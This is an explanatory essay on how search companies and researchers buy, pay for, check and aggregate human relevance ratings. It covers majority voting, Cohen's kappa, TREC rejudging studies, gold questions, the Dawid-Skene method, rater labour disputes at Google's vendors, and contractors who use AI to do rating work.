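For measurement, more queries also help up to a point, because they make an average score less dependent on a few odd cases. But if each query has only a few ratings, the next system tested will return many unrated results. A company that can buy ratings for those results as they appear can keep the number per query small, but researchers building a collection for others to use for twenty years need many ratings per query.

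### Rating an item again or rating a new one

Raters make mistakes, and a company can reduce them by asking several people about the same item. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, worked out when this is worth the money. Suppose there are two possible labels and each rater is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

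*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If each rater is independently right with probability *p* = 0.8, the majority of three raters is right 89.6% of the time (0.512 + 0.384), at three times the price of a single rating. With five raters, this rises to 94.2%. If raters are right only half the time, extra ratings don't make the majority more accurate, and if they are right less often than that, extra ratings make it less accurate.

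With 300 ratings, a company can label 100 items three times each and get about 90 right, or label 300 items once and get about 240 right and 60 wrong. To find out which trains a better model, Sheng and colleagues took 12 standard datasets and flipped labels at random to imitate raters' errors. In one dataset, labelling new examples worked better when raters were right 80% of the time and the model started with 50 examples, while re-rating worked better when raters were right 60% of the time and the model started with 100. In general, re-rating is better when labels are poor and the model already has plenty of examples. It is also better when the items themselves are expensive, but this matters little for a search engine, which has an almost unlimited supply of unrated results.

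Re-rating is more efficient when it is selective. With raters who were right 60% of the time, spreading extra labels evenly gave an average model accuracy of 73.7%. Giving the extra labels to items where both the existing labels and the model were uncertain raised it to 79.5%. A simpler rule is to ask two raters and add a third only if they disagree. If each rater is right 80% of the time, the first two agree on 68% of items, so the average number of ratings per item falls from 3 to 2.32, and the final labels are the same as if three raters had voted on every item.

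This arithmetic assumes that raters' errors are independent, but search raters often make the same ones. They read the same guidelines, look up the same unfamiliar query and may find the same misleading page. Suppose each rater is right 80% of the time, but all of them get the same 10% of items wrong and make independent mistakes on the rest. A majority of three is then right about 87% of the time, and adding more raters can't raise that above 90%. For example, having more of Google's raters judge each result would not correct their tendency to undervalue fresh results. Clearer guidelines or raters with different knowledge would help more.

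When raters differ in skill, their majority vote can also be less accurate than the best rater alone. If three raters are right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, their majority is right only 80% of the time. Companies may therefore give more weight to accurate raters. On a five-point scale there may be no majority, since three people can choose three different grades.

### How large the public datasets are

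Companies rarely publish their ratings, but a few releases show how large these datasets can be. *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview* (Chapelle and Chang, 2011) describes two datasets that Yahoo had used to train its web search and released for a contest in 2010. Microsoft released MSLR-WEB30K from a retired set of Bing ratings. The table lists these alongside Amazon's shopping queries and the research collections.

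| Dataset | Queries | Ratings | Ratings per query | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 1999 | 50 | 86,830 | 1,737 | Relevant or not |
| TREC 2019, passages | 43 | 9,260 | 215 | 0 to 3 |
| MSLR-WEB30K | about 31,500 | 3.8 million | 120 | 0 to 4 |
| Yahoo 2010, both sets | about 36,000 | 880,000 | 24 | 0 to 4 |
| Amazon shopping queries | about 130,000 | 2.6 million | 20 | Four labels |
| MS MARCO passages, training set | about 503,000 | 533,000 | 1 | Marked passages only |

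The number of products Amazon had rated varied by query, up to a maximum of 40, according to *Shopping Queries Image Dataset (SQID)* (2024). Amazon also chose challenging queries, as *Some Practice for Improving the Search Results of E-commerce* (2022) notes, so a model's score on them is a poor guide to how it would do on ordinary shopping searches.

Yahoo and Microsoft published only numerical descriptions of each pair of query and page, without the text. Researchers can train ranking models on those numbers, but they can't re-rate a doubtful result as Arabzadeh and colleagues did with MS MARCO.

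## Hiring raters and what their work costs

About 16,000 people rate search results for Google, and outside companies employ all of them. Pandu Nayak gave the number to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in October 2023. Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023), an overview from the following month, splits the total by region: about 7,000 raters in North America, 4,000 in Asia and the Pacific, 4,000 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and 1,000 in Latin America.

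The raters speak more than 80 languages. Nearly half the raters are in North America, so some languages probably have only a few dozen, and each person's habits have more influence on the ratings for those languages.

Google said in a 2020 video that it had over 10,000 raters, according to the transcript in Search Engine Roundtable's *Video On Google Search Quality Evaluators/Raters* (2020). Rijo was still using the 2023 figure in October 2026, although Google had changed suppliers since 2023.

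### Getting hired and doing a task

Cyrus Shepard, a consultant who helps websites rank higher in Google, applied to be a Google search quality rater to see whether he could get the job. *I Secretly Worked As A Google Search Quality Rater (You Can Too)* is his account of the process. Applicants needed a high school education, language skills and a computer, and had to pass a series of tests on the rater guidelines. He tried without studying and failed. After about two weeks of study and practice tests, he passed, signed a confidentiality agreement and started part-time work at about $15 an hour, with almost no benefits.

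One rater has clients whose income depends on Google's rankings, and he doubts that anyone noticed. A single rater like him can do little damage, because Google combines ratings from many people, but the case shows that Google may know little about the people its vendors hire.

For a typical side-by-side test, Google samples a few hundred searches and assigns them to a group of raters. The raters say which results they prefer and why, and they grade every page listed. Other tasks are narrower, such as judging whether a query contains a spelling mistake.

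Many tasks come with an "average estimated time", and an online tool called RatersHub times the work. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the campaign group TechEquity, a rater at the vendor Telus said he might have five minutes to check whether a three-hour YouTube video breaks the rules. If he takes ten minutes, he gets paid for five, so his hourly wage works much like pay per task.

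### Pay and disputes since 2023

In February 2023 a group of raters protested at Google's headquarters, asking for better pay, sick leave and access to health care. That year US raters won their first pay rise. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, pay for people who had earned as little as $10 an hour rose to $14, with a promise of $15 by the end of the year. AIwire (2024) notes that the rise was smaller than the union had expected, and that Appen, an Australian company that supplied many of the raters, laid off many of its workers. Appen attributed the layoffs to business conditions.

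Vendors were also starting to supply workers to review chatbot answers. Contractors at Appen and Accenture reviewed answers from Bard, then Google's chatbot, for as little as $14 an hour, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

On 20 January 2024 Google told Appen that it was ending their contract, and all the work stopped by 19 March. The contract had brought Appen $82.8 million in 2023, according to Search Engine Roundtable's report on Appen's announcement. Google told Search Engine Land, for its article *Google to cut thousands of search quality rater jobs*, that it was making its supplier arrangements more efficient and would move the rating work to other vendors. It added that Appen, not Google, had managed the raters' pay and benefits.

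Shepard lost his job when the contract ended. He wrote that many people suspected Google of punishing the raters for organising, and that he knew of no raters left in North America. But at least one rater was working there in 2025, when AWU-CWA and TechEquity interviewed Kirn Gill II, who was comparing versions of Google's search results for Telus in Missouri. Google's motive is harder to establish, because the decision came within a year of the pay rise, but Google said it had been restructuring its vendor contracts for more than a year.

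The next dispute was at GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi. Its raters work on Google's AI products, including the chatbot Gemini, and many of them grade and rewrite chatbot answers instead of judging search results. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports pay of at least $16 an hour for generalists and $20 for "super raters", who usually have a master's degree or a doctorate. People hired through staffing agencies earned about two-thirds as much as their colleagues.

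In January 2025 Ricardo Levario, a former teacher who led a team at GlobalLogic, and other union members sent about 1,800 colleagues a survey on pay and conditions. Two weeks later GlobalLogic banned workers from using its social channels during working hours. Levario complained to Hitachi, and GlobalLogic fired him the next working day. It later fired at least two more workers who had spoken up. Separately, it laid off hundreds of raters in the first months of the year, and by May about 1,400 remained.

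Levario filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the right to organise, but the board had too few members to decide cases. He told Fortune (2025) that workers who asked for better conditions faced intimidation or dismissal. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer. Google replied that the raters were employees of Hitachi, which was responsible for their conditions.

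The board had ruled differently for another group of contractors in January 2025, finding that Google was their joint employer and so had to bargain with them, but a court nullified that ruling in April. Raters therefore have to negotiate with each vendor separately, and Google can end its contract with any vendor whose costs rise.

### What the 2025 survey found

AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025) released the results on 30 September. The researchers tested the questions on union members, then posted the survey on social media and shared it through workers' networks. The respondents worked for at least 28 vendors and included chatbot trainers and content checkers as well as search raters.

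The raters surveyed earned a median of $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year. The median hourly wage was $14.60 for part-time employees and $21 for full-time employees. About a quarter of all respondents received no pay for training, and 53% received none for the tests that qualified them for work. Only 23% had health insurance through their employer.

Many also spent unpaid time at their computers waiting for tasks. About a quarter waited more than eight hours a week, and only 30% of respondents said they were paid when there was no work. Someone with 29 paid hours at $15 and eight unpaid hours of waiting averages $11.76 an hour over all 37 hours.

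These percentages are a poor guide to the whole workforce. People with a grievance are more likely to answer a union's survey, and the union was campaigning on the same issues. The report is also inconsistent in places, giving the share of independent contractors as 23% on one page and 19% on another. The wage figures are more believable because they agree with other accounts. Gill said Telus paid $12 to $14 an hour, and Shepard had earned about $15 at Appen.

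Many respondents liked the work itself. They could do it from home at hours that suited them, and a third of them had a disability. Some said they would gladly stay if the pay improved.

### What 600,000 ratings cost

Suppose a company wants ratings for 10,000 queries, with 20 results per query and three raters per result. That makes 600,000 ratings. At one minute each, they take 10,000 hours. At $15 an hour, the wages come to $150,000, or 25 cents per rating.

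The vendor also has to cover its overheads and make a profit. Appen's gross margin on its Google work was 26%, so 74 cents of every dollar Google paid went on direct costs. If wages are the only direct cost, a vendor with that margin has to charge $15 ÷ 0.74, or $20.27, an hour. The same ratings then cost the search company about $203,000, or 34 cents each. Payroll taxes would raise these figures.

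The table shows how the total changes with other wages and working methods.

| Assumptions | Hours | Wages | Price with vendor's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute per rating, $15 an hour | 10,000 | $150,000 | $203,000 |
| The same at $12, the lowest Telus rate Gill reported | 10,000 | $120,000 | $162,000 |
| The same at $20, the starting rate for a GlobalLogic super rater | 10,000 | $200,000 | $270,000 |
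| $15, with a third rater only when the first two disagree | 7,733 | $116,000 | $157,000 |
| Five minutes per rating, $15 an hour | 50,000 | $750,000 | $1,014,000 |

The fourth row assumes, as in the earlier example, that there are two possible labels and that raters are right 80% of the time, so each result needs 2.32 ratings on average. On a scale with more grades, raters would disagree more often and the saving would be smaller.

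The cost of a rating depends far more on how long it takes than on the rater's wage. One minute may be enough to decide whether a page answers a simple query, but a Page Quality rating requires the rater to explore the site and research its reputation. One contractor on Google projects gave five minutes as the limit for a fact-checking task. That is probably too high for a typical search rating, since one task can include several results.

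Checking raters' work also adds to the cost. If one task in ten is a gold question, whose answer the company already knows, the company has to buy about 11% more ratings to get the same number of new ones. It also needs its own staff to write guidelines, prepare tasks and deal with complaints.

Even so, a dataset of this size is cheap for a large search company. Google paid Appen about 400 times as much in 2023, though some of that work was on Bard.

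### In-house judges, vendors and crowds

A company can also use its own employees as judges. They usually cost the most per hour, because the employer pays for benefits and for periods when there is little work. But they can learn the product well and ask an engineer when an instruction makes no sense. NIST's judges for TREC have another advantage, because they usually wrote the information needs themselves. However, any company would struggle to employ enough judges to cover 80 languages, and employees may know which version of a ranking their colleagues hope to launch.

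Google controls the guidelines and the entrance test, while the vendor sets pay and handles dismissals. Vendors can expand or shrink the workforce quickly and hire in many countries, which gives Google raters who know the local language and culture, but not necessarily the subject of the page. GlobalLogic recruited people with advanced degrees partly to get that subject knowledge, but one worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that specialists and non-specialists ended up doing the same tasks.

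Gemini raters could once skip an answer if they lacked the expertise to judge it. In late 2024, Google told them to rate the parts they understood instead, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, which rely on TechCrunch's reporting.

Open crowdsourcing is the cheapest choice. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, anyone with an approved account can pick up small tasks from companies or researchers. The UCLA Anderson Review cites an estimated median wage there of $1.77 an hour. The buyer can reject bad work, but knows little about who did it and can't rely on getting the same workers again. The method suits tasks that need little training, such as the comparisons of two passages that Arabzadeh and colleagues bought.

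Low wages save money only if the work is good enough. Suppose a rater paid $15 an hour picks the right one of two labels 80% of the time. If crowd workers are right 70% of the time, a majority vote of five does slightly better than the single rater, and their combined wages are $8.85 an hour. If they are right only 60% of the time, it takes 17 of them to match the rater, and their combined wages are $30 an hour. The accuracy figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that everyone works at the same speed and makes independent mistakes. Still, a buyer should test a sample of each group's work before comparing prices.

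### Time pressure and accuracy

Paying a fixed amount per task rewards speed. A rater who reads a long article to the end earns less per hour than one who skims the opening, unless the company catches the skimmer. Companies need some limit on the time they pay for each task, because they can't watch remote workers and a purely hourly wage would reward slowness. But a limit causes problems when it is shorter than the time the task requires.

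Hurried raters will probably make the same mistakes as each other, so buying more ratings would do little to correct them. They are likely to overrate pages that look professional and to miss errors further down, and they may skip the search for a site's reputation. Even if their mistakes were independent, rushing raters could cost more than it saves. If rushing cuts each rater's accuracy from 80% to 70%, the company needs a majority vote of nine raters to do as well as three unhurried ones.

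Workers report that time limits are often too short. In the 2025 survey, 69% of respondents had to meet estimated times, and more than half of those said the times often didn't allow accurate work. More than 60% had skipped tasks or passed them on because of the limits, and a third did so frequently every week. Skipping may protect accuracy, but it can leave long and difficult tasks to the workers most willing to guess.

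Futurism reports that a rater told the *Guardian* she felt pressure to work faster while handling AI answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Google replied that the feedback helps it measure its systems but doesn't directly affect them, which is much the same as what it says about search ratings. That reply doesn't address the complaint about time, because hurried ratings would also make the measurements less accurate.

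*The Problems with Proxies* (2024) argues more generally that the practices of those who commission data work undermine its quality. None of this shows how many ratings are wrong because of time limits. A company such as Google, which already has the tasks, raters and timer, could find out by giving the same tasks to randomly chosen groups of raters with different time limits, then comparing their answers with those of experts with no time limit.

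Time pressure also gives raters a reason to let a chatbot do the work. Andrew Lauzon, a super rater at GlobalLogic, said in an interview quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company told raters to ask Gemini about things they didn't know, because their own research could take an hour. In September 2026, *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) relayed a 404 Media report that some people OpenAI pays for similar work had cheated by using AI. A company that pays for human judgement may therefore get a chatbot's opinion instead. When a rater asks Gemini for help in grading Gemini, the model's own mistakes can be marked as correct.

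## Checking ratings and dealing with disagreement

A company that buys 600,000 ratings has no answer key for most of them. The simplest check is to give some of the work to two people and see how often they agree. Some of that agreement will be luck, which statistics can correct for, but raters can also agree because they make the same mistake, and statistics can't correct for that.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

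Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs of query and result.

| | Second rater: relevant | Second rater: irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: relevant | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| First rater: irrelevant | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 70 of the 100 pairs, so their raw agreement is 0.70. They would have agreed on some pairs even if neither had read the pages. The first rater says "relevant" 60% of the time and the second 50%. If their answers were unrelated, both would say "relevant" for 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 of the pairs and "irrelevant" for 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, so chance agreement is 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50.

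Cohen's kappa is the raters' agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most they could have achieved:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for anything worse. An online textbook from the Stanford NLP Group works out chance agreement from the two raters' combined totals, which would give 0.39 here. On a graded scale, a weighted version can count a 3 against a 2 as a smaller disagreement than a 3 against a 0. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters.

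The correction matters most when nearly all the documents are irrelevant, as in a typical TREC pool. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) gives estimates for TREC-4, the 1995 round. Two assessors both marked 4.2% of the documents relevant and 87.0% irrelevant, so they agreed on 91.2%. Someone who marked every document irrelevant without reading it would have agreed with the original assessor slightly more often, on 91.8%. Kappa is 0.44 for the two assessors and 0 for someone who marked everything irrelevant.

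Kappa can also understate how accurate raters are, because it depends on the share of items that are relevant as well as on the raters. Two raters who are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes will agree on 82% of items, whatever that share is. If half the items are relevant, their kappa is 0.64. If only 5% are relevant, chance agreement rises to 76% and kappa falls to 0.25, although the raters are just as accurate. A company that rejects any batch with a kappa below 0.6 would accept their work in the first case and reject it in the second.

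Researchers therefore often report overlap too, which is the number of documents both raters marked relevant divided by the number at least one of them did. In the table above, it is 40/70, or 0.57. Overlap excludes the many documents that both raters easily judged irrelevant.

None of these figures shows that the ratings are right. *Considering assessor agreement in IR evaluation* points out that people who buy crowdsourced ratings often use agreement as a stand-in for quality, without any systematic check that the two are correlated.

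### Judging the same documents again

If raters disagree a lot, a search system's score might depend on who judged the documents. Voorhees (2000) tested this on TREC-4 in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*. The person who wrote each topic (TREC's word for an information need) had already judged its pool of documents. Two more assessors then independently judged a sample of up to 200 relevant and 200 irrelevant documents from each pool. According to NIST, 14 assessors took part.

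The overlap with the topic author's judgements was 0.42 for one set of new assessors and 0.49 for the other. Even these figures are too high, because the sample included about 91% of the documents the author had marked relevant but only 14% of the rest, so it missed many documents that only the new assessor would have marked relevant. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* estimates the overlap across the whole pool at 0.30 and 0.35.

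Voorhees then built alternative answer keys by choosing one of the three assessors for each of 48 topics. She ranked the systems by their scores under different keys and compared the rankings. NIST gives the average Kendall's tau between them as 0.938. TREC-4 had 33 systems in its main task, or 528 pairs of systems, so a tau of 0.938 means that only about 16 pairs switched order on average.

In her slides, *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees reports similar results with other sets of queries, other measures and other groups of assessors. The scores themselves changed with the assessor, so a score is useful for comparing systems under the same judgements but has little meaning alone.

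NIST's assessors had similar backgrounds, while the people who rate search results for a company may know much less about a subject than the people searching. Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, compared three groups:

- "Gold standard" judges had written the topics and were experts in the task for which people needed the information.
- "Silver standard" judges were experts in the task but had not written the topics.
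- "Bronze standard" judges were neither.

Bailey and colleagues found low agreement between the groups of raters. Using a different group's ratings also produced small but consistent differences in the systems' scores and order. They concluded that non-experts may not be able to replace the topic authors and experts, because the systems' relative performance changes.

By this classification, a Google rater is a bronze judge for most queries. That probably matters little for the query "walmart" but a lot for a question about drug interactions. The results of the two experiments are compatible, because Voorhees swapped one trained assessor for another, while Bailey and colleagues also varied what the judges knew.

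A more recent test used conditions closer to web search. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) had eight information retrieval academics rejudge passages from TREC's 2019 deep learning track, with two assigned to each of its 43 queries. The academics graded short passages on a four-grade scale and were given only the query, without the long description of the searcher's need that older TREC topics had.

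Agreement was poor. The academics worked in four pairs, and with NIST's original judgements as a third rater, Fleiss' kappa was between 0.17 and 0.28. Reducing the four grades to two raised it to between 0.31 and 0.44. The ranking of the systems was still fairly stable, with a tau of 0.897.

However, some of the newest systems moved much more than the rest, especially those that used large language models or had learned from their output. Parry and colleagues also turned the academics' averaged grades into a ranking, which got an nDCG of 0.81 when scored against NIST's judgements. The best search systems got 0.78 to 0.80. A system that scored well above 0.81 might only be matching the opinions of NIST's particular assessors, since other careful people don't match them that closely.

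A single expert can also be an unreliable reference. In *NormasTCU* (Fernandes, Castro and colleagues, 2026), four auditors at Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts rated the same legal documents for 46 queries. Although all four helped curate the documents, ranking 15 search systems by one auditor's ratings could produce a different order from ranking them by the four auditors' combined ratings.

### When errors cancel out

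Even when raters disagree about half the relevant documents, their ratings can still rank search systems in nearly the same order, because each system's score is an average over many queries. A strict rater lowers every system's score, which doesn't change the order. Random mistakes favor different systems on different queries, so they tend to cancel out in the average.

Suppose that rater disagreement shifts the difference in nDCG between two systems by about 0.1 on a typical query, in either direction. Averaged over 50 queries, the shift shrinks to 0.1/√50, or about 0.014. A change of raters will then almost never reverse the result if one system is truly better by 0.05, but will reverse it about one time in four if the true difference is only 0.01. With 5,000 queries, the typical shift is 0.0014, and a change of raters will almost never reverse even the smaller difference. This is why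 a large company can detect small improvements with ratings that look unreliable individually.

The calculation assumes that raters' mistakes don't depend on which system returned the page. If raters are too generous to long pages, and one system returns more long pages than the other, extra queries only make the company more confident in the wrong answer.

It also matters whether assessors mark too many or too few documents relevant. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* describes a 2010 simulation by Carterette and Soboroff in which cautious assessors, who marked too few, left the ranking of systems stable, while lenient ones disrupted it. One likely reason is that most documents are irrelevant. In the TREC-4 pool, about 8% of documents were relevant, so if an assessor wrongly accepted just 5% of the irrelevant ones, more than a third of the documents they marked relevant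 would be mistakes.

Using ratings to train a ranking model is riskier than using them to compare systems. The model can average out random mistakes if it sees enough similar examples, but it can't distinguish a consistent habit among raters from real relevance. If raters give long pages an extra half grade, this may help both systems in a comparison about equally, but a model trained on those ratings learns the bonus and applies it to every query.

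In TREC's legal track, teams searched for documents as lawyers do before a trial. Some teams did much of the work by hand, including training software to classify documents. When the organisers corrected the assessors' errors, the teams' relative scores changed a great deal.

### Why raters disagree

A low kappa doesn't show what went wrong, and the remedy for one cause can make another worse.

| Cause | Typical sign | Response |
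|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | One rater misses easy items and contradicts their own earlier ratings | Retrain the rater, allow more time, or stop using them |
| Unclear instructions | Many raters split over the same kind of page, whatever the query | Settle the rule, add an example and rate the affected pages again |
| Ambiguous query | Raters split according to what they think the searcher meant | Add context, or rate each meaning separately |
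| Real difference in taste or view | Raters understand the query in the same way and still stand by their ratings | Keep both judgements, and hire raters who resemble the users |

Parry and colleagues asked the academics to write down what they thought each searcher wanted, and the answers reveal some of these causes. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", a query about speech disorders, one academic imagined a patient's brother or sister who wanted to know what to expect. The other imagined someone with medical knowledge who wanted only the specific types, so this academic rejected nearly every passage. Fleiss' kappa for the query was 0.06.

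Agreement was almost as low, at 0.08, for "is cdg airport in main paris", although both academics thought the searcher needed the distance or travel time from the airport to the city. They disagreed about whether a passage that only placed the airport near Paris deserved partial credit. This query needs a rule about incomplete answers, whereas a sentence about the searcher would help with the first query.

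Other disagreements came from gaps in the instructions. For "do goldfish grow", some passages answered the question but called the fish only "it" or "they". Some academics accepted these passages because the context was obvious, and others rejected them because the passages made no sense alone. In a pilot on ten queries, the academics gave the top grade to about 12% of the passages they judged, compared with 1.5% for NIST's assessors. The academics were also unsure what separated a relevant passage from a highly relevant one.

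Parry and colleagues gave raters fixed descriptions of the need behind three of the queries to see how much this would help. They concluded that the query's wording mattered most, whichever description the rater had. Three queries are too few to settle this, but the result suggests that context won't remove all disagreement.

Longer instructions don't reliably solve the problem either. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* cites an experiment by Webber and colleagues in which more detailed instructions did not reduce assessors' errors. It also cites Grossman and Cormack's analysis of the legal track, which attributed most errors to assessors not following the detailed guidelines they already had. Their sample came from judgements that teams had appealed against, and teams appealed only when they thought the error was clear, so it probably exaggerates the share of plain mistakes.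 Even so, one example of a case that raters disagree on may help more than another page of general advice.

Giving raters the same item again after a few weeks helps identify careless ones. A rater who changes their mind about an obvious page wasn't paying attention. But Voorhees notes that a rater's judgements vary over time, so a few changes on borderline pages are normal.

Raters sometimes disagree because some of them lack knowledge, rather than because their tastes differ. Academics from outside the United States struggled with queries about American subjects, such as "dog day afternoon meaning", which could be about a phrase or about the film *Dog Day Afternoon*. A company can fix this by assigning such queries to someone who knows the country.

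### Gold questions, audits and adjudication

Gold questions, whose answers are already known, are the usual defence against careless raters. How well they work depends on how many each rater gets. Arabzadeh and colleagues used a test of three gold questions with no mistakes allowed. Someone guessing between two passages would pass it one time in eight, and a good worker who is right 95% of the time would fail it one time in seven. With ten gold questions and a pass mark of eight, the guesser would pass about 5% of the time and the good worker would fail about 1% of the time. The longer test is fairer to workers, but the company pays for more answers it already knows.

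A gold question needs an answer that careful people wouldn't dispute. It therefore tests whether a rater is paying attention, but not how well they handle the difficult pages that make up much of the work. If a gold question is debatable, the company will reject raters for disagreeing with the question's author. Gold questions also have to look like ordinary tasks, and the company has to replace them before raters start sharing the answers. Showing raters the right answer and the reason for it after a mistake helps train them, but the question can no longer be used to test them.

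In an audit, an expert re-rates a sample of finished work. The sample should include items on which the original raters agreed, because checking only disagreements would miss cases where they all made the same mistake. If two raters each choose correctly between two options 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, about 6% of the labels they agree on are wrong.

Audits can be cheap. Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, estimate that judging TREC's 1999 collection took more than 700 hours and cost about $15,000, at roughly half a minute per document. At that rate, checking a random 5% would have taken about 35 hours and cost $750. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* reports that rejudging 20 relevant and 20 irrelevant documents per topic predicted the effect of changing assessors almost as well as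 rejudging everything.

A company can stop using a rater who keeps failing these checks, but it should first look at which items they failed. Dismissing everyone who often disagrees with the majority will raise kappa, whether or not the majority was right. It may also remove the only rater who understood the slang in a query or knew that a medical claim was out of date.

In adjudication, a more senior judge settles a disputed rating. In the legal track, the teams whose systems were being tested could appeal against a judgement, and an authority on the topic made the final decision. Appeals direct the expert to mistakes that somebody noticed, but they favour teams with time to complain, and no team has a reason to appeal against a mistake in its favour. *Mix and Match* (2018) proposes another way to use expensive expert judges, by predicting which documents a crowd will probably get wrong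 and sending the experts only those.

### Estimating each rater's error rates

A majority vote gives a careful rater and a sloppy one equal weight. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published an alternative in 1979, for combining several doctors' assessments of the same patients. It estimates how reliable each rater is without any gold questions. At the start nobody knows the true labels or the raters' error rates, so the method works out each from the other in turn:

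1. Guess the labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and calculate how often each rater says "relevant" for relevant pages and for irrelevant ones.
3. Use those rates to calculate the probability that each page is relevant.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo have rated ten pages. R means relevant and I means irrelevant.

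| Number of pages | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | R | R | R | R |
| 1 | R | R | I | R |
| 1 | I | R | R | R |
| 3 | I | R | I | I |
| 2 | I | I | R | I |

By majority vote, five pages are relevant and five are irrelevant. The next table shows how often each rater said "relevant" in each group.

| Rater | For the 5 relevant pages | For the 5 irrelevant pages |
|---|---|---|
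| Ana | 4 (80%) | 0 (0%) |
| Ben | 5 (100%) | 3 (60%) |
| Cleo | 4 (80%) | 2 (40%) |

Ana called one page irrelevant, while the other two raters called it relevant. Half the pages are in each group, so each calculation for this page starts with 0.5 and multiplies it by the probability of each rater's answer.

- If the page is relevant: 0.5 × 0.2 × 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.08
- If the page is irrelevant: 0.5 × 1.0 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12

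The probability that the page is relevant is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.12), or 40%. Ben and Cleo outvoted Ana, but the method now gives her answer, "not relevant", the higher probability, because Ben and Cleo also rate many irrelevant pages as relevant.

The same calculation gives 10% for each of the three pages that only Ben accepted. The four pages that Ana accepted get 100%, and the two that only Cleo accepted get 0%. In the next round, the expected number of relevant pages is 4 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 4.7. Ana accepted four of them, so her estimated success rate on relevant pages rises from 80% to 85%, and her rating will count for more the next time she disagrees with the others.

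The estimates of 100% and 0% are too extreme. Ana accepted none of five irrelevant pages, but she might still accept one later. On real data, analysts usually add a small allowance for mistakes that haven't happened yet, and they need far more than ten pages. A four-grade scale requires even more pages, because the method has to estimate how often each rater gives each grade to pages of each true grade. These estimates make it possible to use ratings from someone who always marks one grade too low, since a predictable error is easy to correct.

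The method helps most when some raters are more reliable than others. If they are all about equally reliable, its answers will usually be close to those of a majority vote.

The method also assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. If most of them share a misconception, it will treat the misconception as the truth and assign a high error rate to the few who are right.

### Keeping the spread of ratings

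Majority votes, adjudication and Dawid and Skene's method all produce a single label, which is a problem when raters disagree for good reasons. Suppose 60% of people think a satirical site is a good result for a politician's name and 40% think it is a bad one. A majority vote records it as good. If the same 40% are outvoted on every query of this kind, the training data will contain nothing about what they wanted. The Stanford NLP Group's textbook says that variation in human judgements "is not a problem to be solved", because a search system has to satisfy the same varied people.

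An alternative is to train the model on the spread of ratings. Instead of giving the satirical site a label of 1, engineers give it 0.6, the share of raters who approved. The model predicts a probability *p*, and the training program tries to minimise

−[0.6 ln *p* + 0.4 ln(1 − *p*)]

This is lowest when *p* is 0.6. With the majority label, the formula would be −ln *p*, and training would push *p* towards 1.

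With graded ratings, engineers can keep the whole distribution, which contains more information than the average. Suppose every rater gives one page a 2, while another page gets a 3 from half the raters and a 1 from the rest. Both average 2. Under the common nDCG gain of 2^rating − 1, averaging the ratings first gives both pages a gain of 3. Calculating the gain for each rater and then averaging still gives the first page 3, but gives the second (7 + 1)/2, or 4, so the divisive page ranks above the one that everybody found decent. A company that would rather avoid disappointing people should choose a different gain, but it can do so only if it has kept the individual ratings.

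Measuring how much opinions differ takes many raters. If 60% of people approve of a page, most of a five-person panel will still disapprove of it 32% of the time. Paying for more raters per page means covering fewer queries, which usually harms a model more than having fewer raters per page. The raters may also differ from the users, so even an accurate measure of raters' opinions may not reflect what users think. Careless rating also produces disagreement, so the company still has to remove bad work before measuring differences of opinion.

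The spread of ratings is most useful for matters of taste and for queries with several meanings, where a search engine can include results for each group. It is a bad guide to facts. If two raters out of five believe a false claim about a vaccine, a page that repeats the claim should not get a label of 0.4.

### Raters who use AI

The checks above assume that the ratings come from people. Cox (2026) reported in 404 Media's *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for cheating with AI. Agencies that manage more than 10,000 contractors are auditing their staff for this, according to internal documents described in Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026). The dismissals show that some contractors use AI to cheat, but not how often, because they include only the people who got caught.

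Estimates of how much crowd workers use AI to do their tasks vary widely. In 2023, researchers at the Swiss university EPFL asked crowd workers to summarise medical abstracts and estimated that the workers had used AI for between 33% and 46% of the work, as Equity Mates' *the people paid to train ai are outsourcing their work to ai* reports.

Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, found little sign of AI in survey answers, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). But Prolific used participants with high approval ratings, and it sells access to such people. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College who had shown that chatbots could get into online surveys, declined to take part. He said nobody outside the company could verify the result because Prolific had not let other researchers use its detection tool.

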